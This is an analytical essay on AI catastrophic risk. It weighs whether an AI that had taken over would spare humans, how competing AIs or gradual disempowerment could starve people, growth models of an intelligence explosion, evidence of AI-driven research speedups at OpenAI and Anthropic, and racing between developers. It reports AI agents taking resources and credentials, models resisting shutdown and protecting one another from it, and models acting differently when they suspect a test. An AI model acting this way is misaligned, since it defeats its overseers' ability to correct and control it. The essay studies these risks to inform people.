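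The fall from 39% to 3.1% counts against the idea that more capable AI must be greedier, since Mythos 5.2 is also better than its predecessors at finding security flaws. It suggests that developers can train away at least some of this behavior, as Thorstad's objections would lead us to expect. But the improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than earlier models that it was in a test. A model that leaves other people's files alone during a small task might also behave differently if it were running an industry.

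All of these cases fall far short of competition for Earth's resources. The agents took processing time, network access and login details that people had already produced. They didn't deprive anyone of food, water or a livable climate, and they depended on people to keep the computers running. To overheat Earth against human wishes, AI systems would have to run mines, factories and power plants with little human help, and keep expanding them while people tried to stop them.

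## Whether sparing humans would cost too much

An AI powerful enough to make Earth unlivable could also choose to keep people alive. Whether it did would depend on how much it had to give up and how much it cared about them. If sparing people meant giving up almost nothing, an AI might do it even if it cared about them only slightly.

Christiano argued along these lines in his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* and guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Both consider what happens after misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power from humans. The argument is simplest if a single AI or a group of closely cooperating AIs is in charge.

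### The price of a short delay

For an AI, the main drawback of sparing humans is lost time. To keep Earth livable, it would have to build more slowly on Earth or move its factories into space sooner than it would like. Christiano thought this would delay it by more like a month than a year, and that the delay might be only hours or days if AI develops as explosively as MIRI expects. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

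A rough calculation shows that such a delay matters little. Because the universe is expanding, a spacecraft that leaves Earth today at almost the speed of light can only reach galaxies now within about 16.5 billion light-years. If it leaves a year later, that limit is one light-year closer, and the volume it can reach shrinks by 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or about one part in 5.5 billion. A month's delay reduces that volume by about one part in 66 billion.

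The share of its resources an AI would need to spare humans also depends on what it preserves. Greenblatt thinks that keeping Earth itself in good condition would take the most, though still probably less than a billionth. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in shelters would take less. Scanning people's brains and running their minds as software would take even less, perhaps a trillionth.

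An AI that cared very little about humans might choose an option that used fewer resources, such as sheltering people or uploading their minds. Shelters would prevent extinction even if they held only a few thousand people and everyone else died. Greenblatt counts uploading as survival if the person consents to it, or would on reflection, but someone who thinks a digital copy is a different person would say humanity had died out.

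### How small a concern would be enough

Christiano compares the AI's position with humanity's. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would willingly spend much more than that on goals such as preserving the environment, helping aliens and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI's preferences were this varied, one of them might well be to keep people alive.

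In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replied that an AI would not spare Earth just because it would lose little by doing so. Earth intercepts about 0.000000045% of the sun's light, so an AI that enclosed the sun in energy collectors could leave a gap for Earth's sunlight and lose only that share. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, but Arnault would not send you $77 just because you asked.

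Yudkowsky is right that an AI would not have a reason to spare humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. His comparison with Arnault is less convincing as a reply to Christiano, who was discussing an AI that cares about people a little. Arnault may ignore a stranger's request for $77, but he would presumably pay $77 to avoid killing eight billion people.

However, people can easily underestimate how much the AI has to care. One reader of Greenblatt's post imagined an AI that gains 1,000 points for every star it uses and loses one point for every person it kills. Killing all eight billion people would lose it as many points as it could gain from eight million stars, and the reader expected it to slow its expansion to spare them. But the galaxies within reach contain something like 10<sup>21</sup> stars, and the AI would lose about 15 billion of them by delaying for a month,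 so it would kill everyone to avoid the delay. To spare people, it would have to value each life at about two stars.

The argument is therefore strongest for an AI that would give up a small share of everything it could have, rather than a fixed amount per person. People often do the same. A society that becomes ten times richer, for example, usually spends more on nature reserves.

### Where the concern might come from

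The most obvious reason an AI might care about humans is its training. Developers train language models to be considerate, and some of that consideration might survive in an AI misaligned enough to take over. Christiano thought there were many plausible ways for an AI to care a little about the civilization that created it, and said he knew of no concrete example of an intelligent system that reliably wouldn't.

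An AI might also spare people because somebody else would give it something in return. It could keep them alive, or store scans of their brains, in case it later met aliens who valued them. Greenblatt includes "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each help the other because each predicts that the other will do the same. Soares accepted that an AI might sell stored brain scans to aliens, but he thought most people who ask why an AI would kill us have something more ordinary in mind.

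Uncertainty could also give an AI a reason to spare humans. Christiano suggested that humans who had kept control of their own AI might simulate other AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that had just taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation. If it thought the chance was one in a million, and sparing people took a billionth of its resources, kindness would be worthwhile for any reward above a thousandth of those resources. This argument only works if the AI cares about such rewards, which Greenblatt says isn't obvious.

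Soares and Yudkowsky think an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly in a way that would help them. This is one of the two main points of *Its Favorite Things*, another online supplement to their book. Soares explains part of the reasoning in *niceness is unnatural*. Human kindness evolved because it happened to help our ancestors have descendants, and many of its details could have turned out differently. If a very different mind filled in those details its own way, people probably wouldn't recognize the result as kindness.

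Soares writes that an AI replacing humans with a version it liked better would be like people setting out to preserve nature but changing it deeply to stop wild animals from suffering.

One participant in the discussion of Soares's post proposed a kind of concern that avoids this problem. An AI trained on human culture might learn to respect other beings' boundaries. It wouldn't want to create humans if there were none, but it would be reluctant to interfere with those who already existed, and this wouldn't require a detailed picture of a good human life.

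Soares's argument is also weaker for an AI trained on human writing than for a mind that developed without it, because the training data contains the human details. But an AI can learn what people mean by kindness without becoming kind, and nobody has observed how a model behaves once it has no reason to please people.

A slight dislike of humans would matter as much as a slight concern for them. Christiano mentioned that an AI might not like humans very much, or might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data center, and neither preference would have to be strong.

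### Trade and the fate of horses

People might also survive by being useful to an AI, as cows have survived by being useful to humans. Soares answers that we keep cows because we can't yet turn the material in them into anything more useful, and that there may be far fewer cows once laboratories can grow meat. He likewise expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

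Horses are his example of animals that lost their usefulness. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 but about 3 million in 1960, after cars, trucks and tractors took over their work.

Comparative advantage doesn't rule out a similar fate for people, because the wage an AI would pay them might not be enough to live on. If a person's work is worth $5 a day to an AI, and the land and energy that feed that person could earn it $20 a day, the AI would do better to take the land. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, that hiring people might also be more trouble than it was worth, just as businesses don't want to employ 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour.

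But horses are not extinct. Soares says this is because some people like having them around, which is the kind of slight concern that Christiano and Greenblatt have in mind. The horse analogy is a good argument against relying on trade, but it also suggests that a species can survive after it stops being useful if those with power over it care about it a little. It is less reassuring about mass death, since the number of horses and mules fell by nearly 90%.

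### Impatience and mistakes

Greenblatt lists several cases in which a slight concern for people would not be enough, including one in which the AI is impatient. If an AI valued the future just 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce that value by about 0.08%. That is roughly 55 million times the loss from the shrinking of the reachable universe over the same month, so the AI would have to care much more about people to accept the delay. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI is also less likely to take over, because power that takes years to win is worth less to it and a deal with humans is worth more.

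An AI might also care slightly about people and still fail to act on it. Human organizations almost never do well at pursuing extremely small priorities unrelated to their main work, because even an easy task takes some attention. Greenblatt thinks it is plausible but unlikely that an AI would know it slightly preferred to keep people alive and never act on that preference. An AI that was reorganizing a whole planet would at least be aware of people when it made its plans.

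A slight concern for humans would do little to restrain an AI that was still fighting for control and thought killing people would help it win.

### When several AIs compete

Greenblatt's remaining exception is rivalry between AIs. If several AIs are racing to expand and can't agree to slow down, any one that stops to protect people may fall behind, even though a few days' delay would barely change the total the AIs could eventually have. This is why Christiano considers war between AI systems the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover.

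Suppose two AIs each control half of today's industry, and one of them protects people by growing 1% more slowly, so that its industry doubles 99 times while its rival's doubles 100 times. Industry would have to double about 44 times to use all of the sun's energy. By then the rival would be larger by a factor of

2<sup>0.44</sup> ≈ 1.36,

and the AI that protected people would have about 42% of the total instead of half. It would have lost about 15% of what it could have had.

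Without a rival, protecting people would only delay the same AI. If its industry doubled once a year, it would need about 44.4 years instead of 44 to use all the sun's energy. This delay of a little over five months would lose it less than a tenth of a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Protecting people would therefore lose the AI nearly two billion times as many resources with a rival as without one.

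If industry doubled quickly, a complete pause would be worse for an AI than slightly slower growth. The table shows the share an AI would have left if it stopped growing for a month while an equally large rival continued.

| Time industry takes to double | Share left after a one-month pause |
|---|---|
| One year | 49% |
| One month | 33% |
| One week | 5% |

Faster growth might shorten the pause, though. An industry that doubled every week could probably build shelters or move into space in much less than a month. The danger is greatest if protecting people takes a fixed amount of time that growth can't shorten, or if the AIs are already fighting. An AI that fell behind in a war could lose everything, so it might take land and energy from people even if it would have left them alone in peacetime.

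Both AIs could avoid the loss by agreeing to slow down equally. Neither would then lose any of its share, and sparing people would require only slightly more sacrifice than it does for a single AI. The obstacles are those Fearon described for countries, such as broken promises and disagreement about who would win.

An agreement between AIs would not necessarily include people. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post said that several AIs could divide up the universe among themselves and "forget to include humanity in negotiations". Another noted that colonial powers fought one another constantly, and expected that rival AIs would still coordinate to disempower humans. But if even one AI with some bargaining power cared slightly about people, it could ask the others during such negotiations to leave Earth alone, which would take very little from them.

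### How people could lose their food supply without a takeover

People might also lose what they need because machines outbid them for it, as Moravec imagined. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which this kills nearly everyone, although nobody aims to kill humans.

In their story, language models take over business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common household assistants from 2027. People befriend the robots, and some countries grant the robots legal rights. In 2030, fleets of robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon do almost all work of economic value. They also become the main customers, so companies increasingly serve robots instead of people. In more and more regions, farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other equipment for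 machines. Food runs short, and in some places pollution rises to levels that poison people but don't affect machines. Humans protest, but they are now a minority of voters and have little money. Agriculture is abandoned worldwide, and within a few years most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects.

Some of the harm in the story is intended, since the machines kill people who protest violently "as pests". The story also falls slightly short of extinction, because Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" to mean killing all or almost all humans. The last survivors would have to be able to feed themselves without buying anything, and the story doesn't explain what happens to them.

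### From lost wages to lost food

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why people might be unable to stop such a process. People influence society deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the economy and the state can't function without them. This second kind of influence protects even people who can't vote. As Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours, the government of North Korea still has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

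The process begins when AI replaces workers and their wages disappear. Governments then get more of their tax revenue from AI companies and less from workers, and they need fewer people as soldiers and officials. They lose little by ignoring their citizens, so citizens lose political influence and find it harder to get laws that tax the machine economy or reserve land for farming. Land and energy go to whoever pays most, the machine economy grows further, and people lose still more influence. Eventually, people may be unable to afford food.

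Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people control a shrinking share of the economy but may still be getting richer, and absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their own needs. The first can turn into the second if the price of something essential rises faster than people's incomes. Suppose the land needed to feed people costs 1% of their income, their income grows by 10% a year, and machine companies bid up the price of using land by 30% a year. After about 28 years, the land would cost all of their income, even though they would be earning about 14 times as much as at the start.

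*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a similar sequence as a flowchart, in which the widespread use of AI leads to lost jobs and then to people being unable to afford to survive. It concludes that much of the work of preventing harm would happen late in the sequence, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

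### Whether ownership would protect people

People who lose their wages could still live on income from what they own. Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could help small groups seize power, makes this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems can't own property, everything they earn goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems can own property, their wages may fall to the cost of running them, because they are easy to copy. If their wages stay high, governments can take more than half in tax and give it to people. Davidson expects wealth to become extremely concentrated, but in the hands of humans.

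Duvenaud thinks ownership is more fragile than this suggests. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had all the political connections, yet most of the new wealth from industrialization went to other people. He also mentions that several leading AI companies weren't publicly traded, so ordinary savers couldn't invest in them directly. But by his account the aristocrats became only a little poorer in absolute terms, so his example fits a loss of relative power much better than starvation.

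AI systems might also stop respecting human property. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, argues in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they wouldn't if they had property of their own. The other 49 American states could change the Constitution and divide up Alaska's wealth, but people in every state would worry that they might be next. When the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories after 1917, Assadi says, industrial output fell by 80%.

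The host, Daniel Filan, replied that AIs could adopt a rule that allows taking property only from those who do no useful work. Humans who produced nothing would lose theirs, but AIs that were still useful would have no reason to worry. Assadi answered that newer systems will eventually make today's AIs obsolete too, so none of them should want such a rule. This is a good answer if AIs expect to become obsolete and can't be upgraded. If they can be upgraded, Filan's rule is safe for them again, unless people can be upgraded too.

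Even perfectly secure property rights wouldn't protect everyone. A landowner could get rich by selling a farm to a machine company while a tenant with no savings went hungry, without anyone breaking the law. People would have enough to live on only if they owned enough themselves or if someone shared with them.

### Redistribution and voting

Governments could redistribute wealth so that humans get a share. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that the standard reasons for markets and democracy mostly still apply after AI transforms the economy, and that democracies can commit themselves to peaceful redistribution. It adds that pessimists underestimate the institutions that have kept liberal societies going despite similar predictions of crisis.

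Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution would make people depend on the state, rather than the economy, for food just as the state stopped depending on them for taxes and labor. They compare this with rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil and have less need to satisfy their citizens. But several of the oil-rich monarchies in the Persian Gulf give their citizens generous benefits while allowing them very little political power. This is fair evidence that a state can disempower people once it no longer needs their taxes, but also that it may continue to feed them.

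Duvenaud worries that if a universal basic income were people's only income, they could get ahead only by campaigning for a larger share, and governments might respond by limiting their citizens' influence. Governments would also have to decide who qualified. A country that paid every new person a good income might have to restrict births, and if digital minds could claim the money too, they could multiply much faster than humans.

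Voting might not settle these questions in people's favor. Duvenaud expects many politicians to promise to protect human jobs, but thinks they will find it very hard to slow automation while other countries keep automating. He notes that nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. He believes governments have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years mainly because free and educated citizens made countries richer and stronger.

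Davidson accepts much of this but thinks it leads to rule by a small group, because the people who run the leading governments and AI companies would still be in charge. These leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement, and they would have truthful AI advisers if developers had solved the alignment problem. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed. This is a serious objection to the idea that gradual disempowerment would cause extinction, because humanity would not be extinct if even a few thousand wealthy people survived.

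To answer his own objection, Davidson describes a world in which about 20 leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete. Their AI systems are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People who let the AI pursue some of its own goals gain an advantage over people who don't. They come to believe the AI's goals are as good as anyone's and prefer assistants that play down the long-term dangers. Those who want the truth use AI less and lose influence. Everyone's position worsens, including the elite's. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still less worrying than AI systems that deliberately seek power.

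He also points out that a gradual process gives people time to respond. Duvenaud answers that seeing a disaster coming doesn't always help people cooperate to prevent it, as in the years before the First World War. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption needs defending, because millions of people with no income and nothing to lose could disrupt the power supplies and factories that the machines depend on.

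### Whether abundance would last

If AI makes nearly everything cheap, people might be able to live on a very small income. Duvenaud agrees that this could be true for a long time. He imagines people in luxury apartments, with little influence but no pressing problems, while the machine economy keeps growing. The danger comes after the economy has doubled many more times, when land or energy becomes scarce again. A family living on an acre might then look "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run millions of digital minds.

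Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, objected that Earth is a negligible part of the solar system, so the machines could easily set some of it aside for humans forever. Duvenaud asked in reply who would commit to that. He compared people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A city with a single government might protect the forest because its citizens like monkeys. Without a single government, the person who lives next to the last few trees has a strong reason to clear them, even if they matter little to the city as a whole.

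He concludes that the only stable good outcomes probably involve strong global coordination, although a badly designed world authority could make a bad outcome permanent. AI may eventually make such coordination much easier, but he worries that people may have lost most of their influence by then and that the machines would reach an agreement without them.

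## How AI research could speed up beyond human control

People would have time to notice and respond to a slow loss of influence, but much less time if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Good described this possibility in his paper on the first ultraintelligent machine, by which he meant a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

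An intelligence explosion doesn't follow from Good's premises, though he treated it as certain. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Each machine improves on the last, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. Whether there is an explosion depends on how large the improvements are and how long each takes.

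In today's version of the argument, a company trains a model that can do the work of its AI researchers, runs many copies of it, and uses their discoveries to train a better model, which does the next round of research. This is called recursive self-improvement, although no machine has to redesign itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that research could speed up abruptly, because the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labor of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. If AI systems now did 1% as much research as people, and their output multiplied by 25 every year, they would do a quarter as much as people after one year and about six times as much after two. Total research effort would then be about seven times what it was at the start.

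### A growth equation for AI research

Economists have a simple equation for how research improves a technology. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed set of chips, and let *L* be the amount of research labor spent on improving it. Then, in suitable units,

growth rate of *A* = *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labor helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as much labor to double the pace of progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. If β is 0.4, the same team progresses at 76% of its earlier rate once *A* has doubled.

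With a fixed team of human researchers, each doubling therefore takes longer than the last. This could change when AI does the research. Better software lets the same chips run more or faster AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>, and each doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the last.

If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If β is 0.6 instead, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and progress slows. The table shows how the difference adds up if the first doubling takes a year.

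| β (with λ = 0.5) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7.5 years | 11 years |
| 0.5 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.6 | 14 years | 42 years |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 15 years. That is impossible, so the equation must fail before then, presumably as the software approaches the best that its chips allow.

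Even in the last row, software would improve a thousandfold in 14 years, or in 14 months if the first doubling took a month instead of a year. The time people have to react therefore depends on how fast progress already is when AI takes over the research, as well as on the exponents.

Progress accelerates if λ ÷ β is above 1. No fully automated laboratory exists, so researchers estimate this ratio from the history of human research on software. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Estimates for some other kinds of software, including image recognition, are above 1. These figures are rough, and several are close enough to 1 that a modest error would reverse the conclusion.

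### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that people who expect an intelligence explosion have not justified the rapid, sustained growth it requires. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Computer chips are the standard example. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of transistors on a chip had come to require about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

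This is good evidence that β is above zero, but an explosion only requires β to be smaller than λ. Transistor density doubled about every two years for four decades, a roughly millionfold increase. The pace stayed steady because an 18-fold increase in research labor offset the growing difficulty, so 18<sup>λ</sup> = 1,000,000<sup>β</sup>, and β was only about a fifth of λ. If the number of chip researchers had grown in proportion to transistor density, progress would have accelerated greatly. AI software may be different, but the example supports Thorstad less than it first seems to.

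His doubts about measuring intelligence are harder to answer. Software that is twice as efficient may not be twice as intelligent. In chess, for instance, programmers have had to multiply computing power again and again to get steady gains in playing strength. More efficient software would still let a company run more copies of its AI researcher, but if those copies are mediocre, even a thousand of them may never come up with an idea that one excellent researcher would.

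Thorstad also points out that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. In AI research, the most likely bottleneck is computing power for experiments. An AI doing research can think of a new training method in seconds, but testing it may take thousands of chips several weeks.

We can include this in the equation by replacing *L* with √(*L* × *K*), where *K* is the computing power available for experiments. If *K* stays fixed, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, each doubling takes 11% longer than the last instead of 7% less time. If extra labor is useless without extra experiments, each doubling takes 32% longer than the last. A shortage of computing power could therefore make progress slow down instead of accelerating.

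But better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. A method that halves the computing power needed to train a model lets researchers train twice as many test models on the same chips. *K* then grows with *A*, and progress accelerates again. More efficient software helps less with ideas that researchers can only judge in full-size training runs, and companies keep making those runs larger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010.

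### The acceleration in OpenAI's models

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Its figures allow a more direct look at the pace of progress. They show how well models from GPT-3.5 onward could each predict the company's own computer code after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large collection of text.

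The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and lower is better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next fragment of text a probability of 37%, and the later model gave it 47%.

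That improvement looks small for such a large change in what the models can do. This may partly answer Thorstad, since a modest gain on one measure can bring very important abilities. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, but has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times faster. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate but less than six months at the new one.

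This is strong evidence that pretraining has accelerated, but much weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

The commenter gw (2026) thinks in *gw's Shortform* that ordinary catching up could explain most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research paying off at once. In gw's view, human researchers solved an old problem and then used the extra computing power that had accumulated.

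The slow earlier period also exaggerates the contrast. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models became much more capable in those years, but mainly through later stages of training and learning to reason step by step, which this measure leaves out. Progress in their overall ability has therefore sped up by less than a factor of seven. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into fragments.

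Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of discoveries about pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The comparison is imperfect, because a computer can check a proof without running a large experiment. Pachocki accepts that AI research relies more on experiments, but says AI researchers have often missed simple insights for years.

### How much AI research AI already does

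METR also studied automation from inside Anthropic, where its staff worked for eleven weeks from August to October 2026 with access to interviews and internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

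All these numbers are uncertain. METR's best estimate of the acceleration, based on an index of benchmark scores, was 1.9-fold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate real progress, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

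Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model gave a much higher figure. In informal polls, they said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered this very weak evidence. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned a lower figure. It asked whether Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI help if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking, which its author considered very unlikely.

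Even if employees really did work 12 times faster at some tasks, the company as a whole might only double its pace. If AI makes people 12 times faster at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, such as waiting for experiments, the whole job goes about twice as fast. Even if AI did its 55% instantly, the job would go only 2.2 times as fast, so further gains would have to come from the other 45%.

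A doubled pace also doesn't show that λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.5, if AI multiplied research labor by four and then stopped improving, the pace of progress would double and later slow down again. An explosion requires the acceleration to continue. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that METR's data fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at about 1.6 times the earlier rate. On this reading, the jump explains only part of the speedup, but it leaves less of a trend to extrapolate.

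By June 2026 Claude had taken over much of the routine coding at Anthropic and was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*. In May it succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a repeated test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as much code as before, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

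People still direct the research. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Another METR experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, suggests why. Six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already improved dozens of times. Human work on this task had cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The AI agents could spend up to $10,000 per run, but the two best models achieved gains of only about 1% and 1.5%. On budgets above about $3,300, even the best agent was worse value than a person. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very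 original. Developers have since released stronger models, so the $3,300 threshold is out of date.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks generally make AI look better at research than it is. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where work is messier than a test with a clear right answer. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than influential forecasts had predicted. This is a good reason not to extend benchmark trends into 2027 without adjustment. But OpenAI's systems were still improving at real work. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that finding.

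### What control needs time for

Faster research is dangerous mainly because it can widen the gap that Sienicki and Sienicki describe between AI's capabilities and people's ability to control it. However, a wider gap does not necessarily mean that control has failed.

METR's work at Anthropic illustrates both points. Anthropic finished training two more models during METR's eleven-week study. On the day METR published the results, it also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15, almost four months earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, so the delay did no obvious harm. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

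An eleven-week test works well if a company trains one important model a year, because the results describe its newest model for the rest of the year. If a new model arrives every eight weeks, the results are out of date before the testers finish. Tests also need more preparation as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

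Once a test has revealed dangerous behavior, researchers have to understand it. In the shutdown experiments, it took a second team and several thousand runs to find that unclear instructions explained much of the resistance. This work may become harder as it becomes more urgent. OpenAI expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable as pretraining improves.

Developers then have to correct the fault, which can mean retraining the model, testing it again and replacing every copy in use. If the faulty model has meanwhile helped to design its successor or write the successor's training data, they may have to check the successor and that data for the same fault.

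Lawmaking is slower still, and AI may not speed it up much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a US regulator that took almost a month after the trial results to meet about a Covid vaccine, possibly because the law requires it to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A month matters much more if AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the US government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had needed to decide within 24 hours.

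People could keep control of AI if it sped up testing and correction as much as research. AI systems can already run thousands of tests in the time a person needs for one, and Pachocki expects them to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring. But he thinks those fields are unlikely to advance fast enough to make it acceptable to speed up pretraining as much as AI could allow. People would also have to trust the AI systems doing the checking, which is difficult if models sometimes protect one another from shutdown.

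If methods of controlling AI don't improve as fast as AI does, a misaligned model could gain the ability to defeat humanity while people are still testing its predecessor. Developers could prevent this if they were willing to finish testing each model before training the next.

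## Why developers might not stop in time

Testing each model fully before training the next takes time, and a company that does so may fall behind one that doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much risk such competition could lead developers to take.

### Trading safety for speed

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

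Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to the losing teams, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that µ is 2, *e* is 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Two teams both take full precautions. If one lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005, which is worth about 0.005 to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and 1% of those wins now end in disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so the team has no reason to lower its safety.

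With five teams, a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 still gains 0.005. The extra risk loses it only 0.002, because it would have won only a fifth of the time. All five teams keep lowering their safety until it reaches 0.4, where the chance of disaster is 60%. Armstrong and his co-authors also derived formulas for the risk when teams know more about one another.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
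|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

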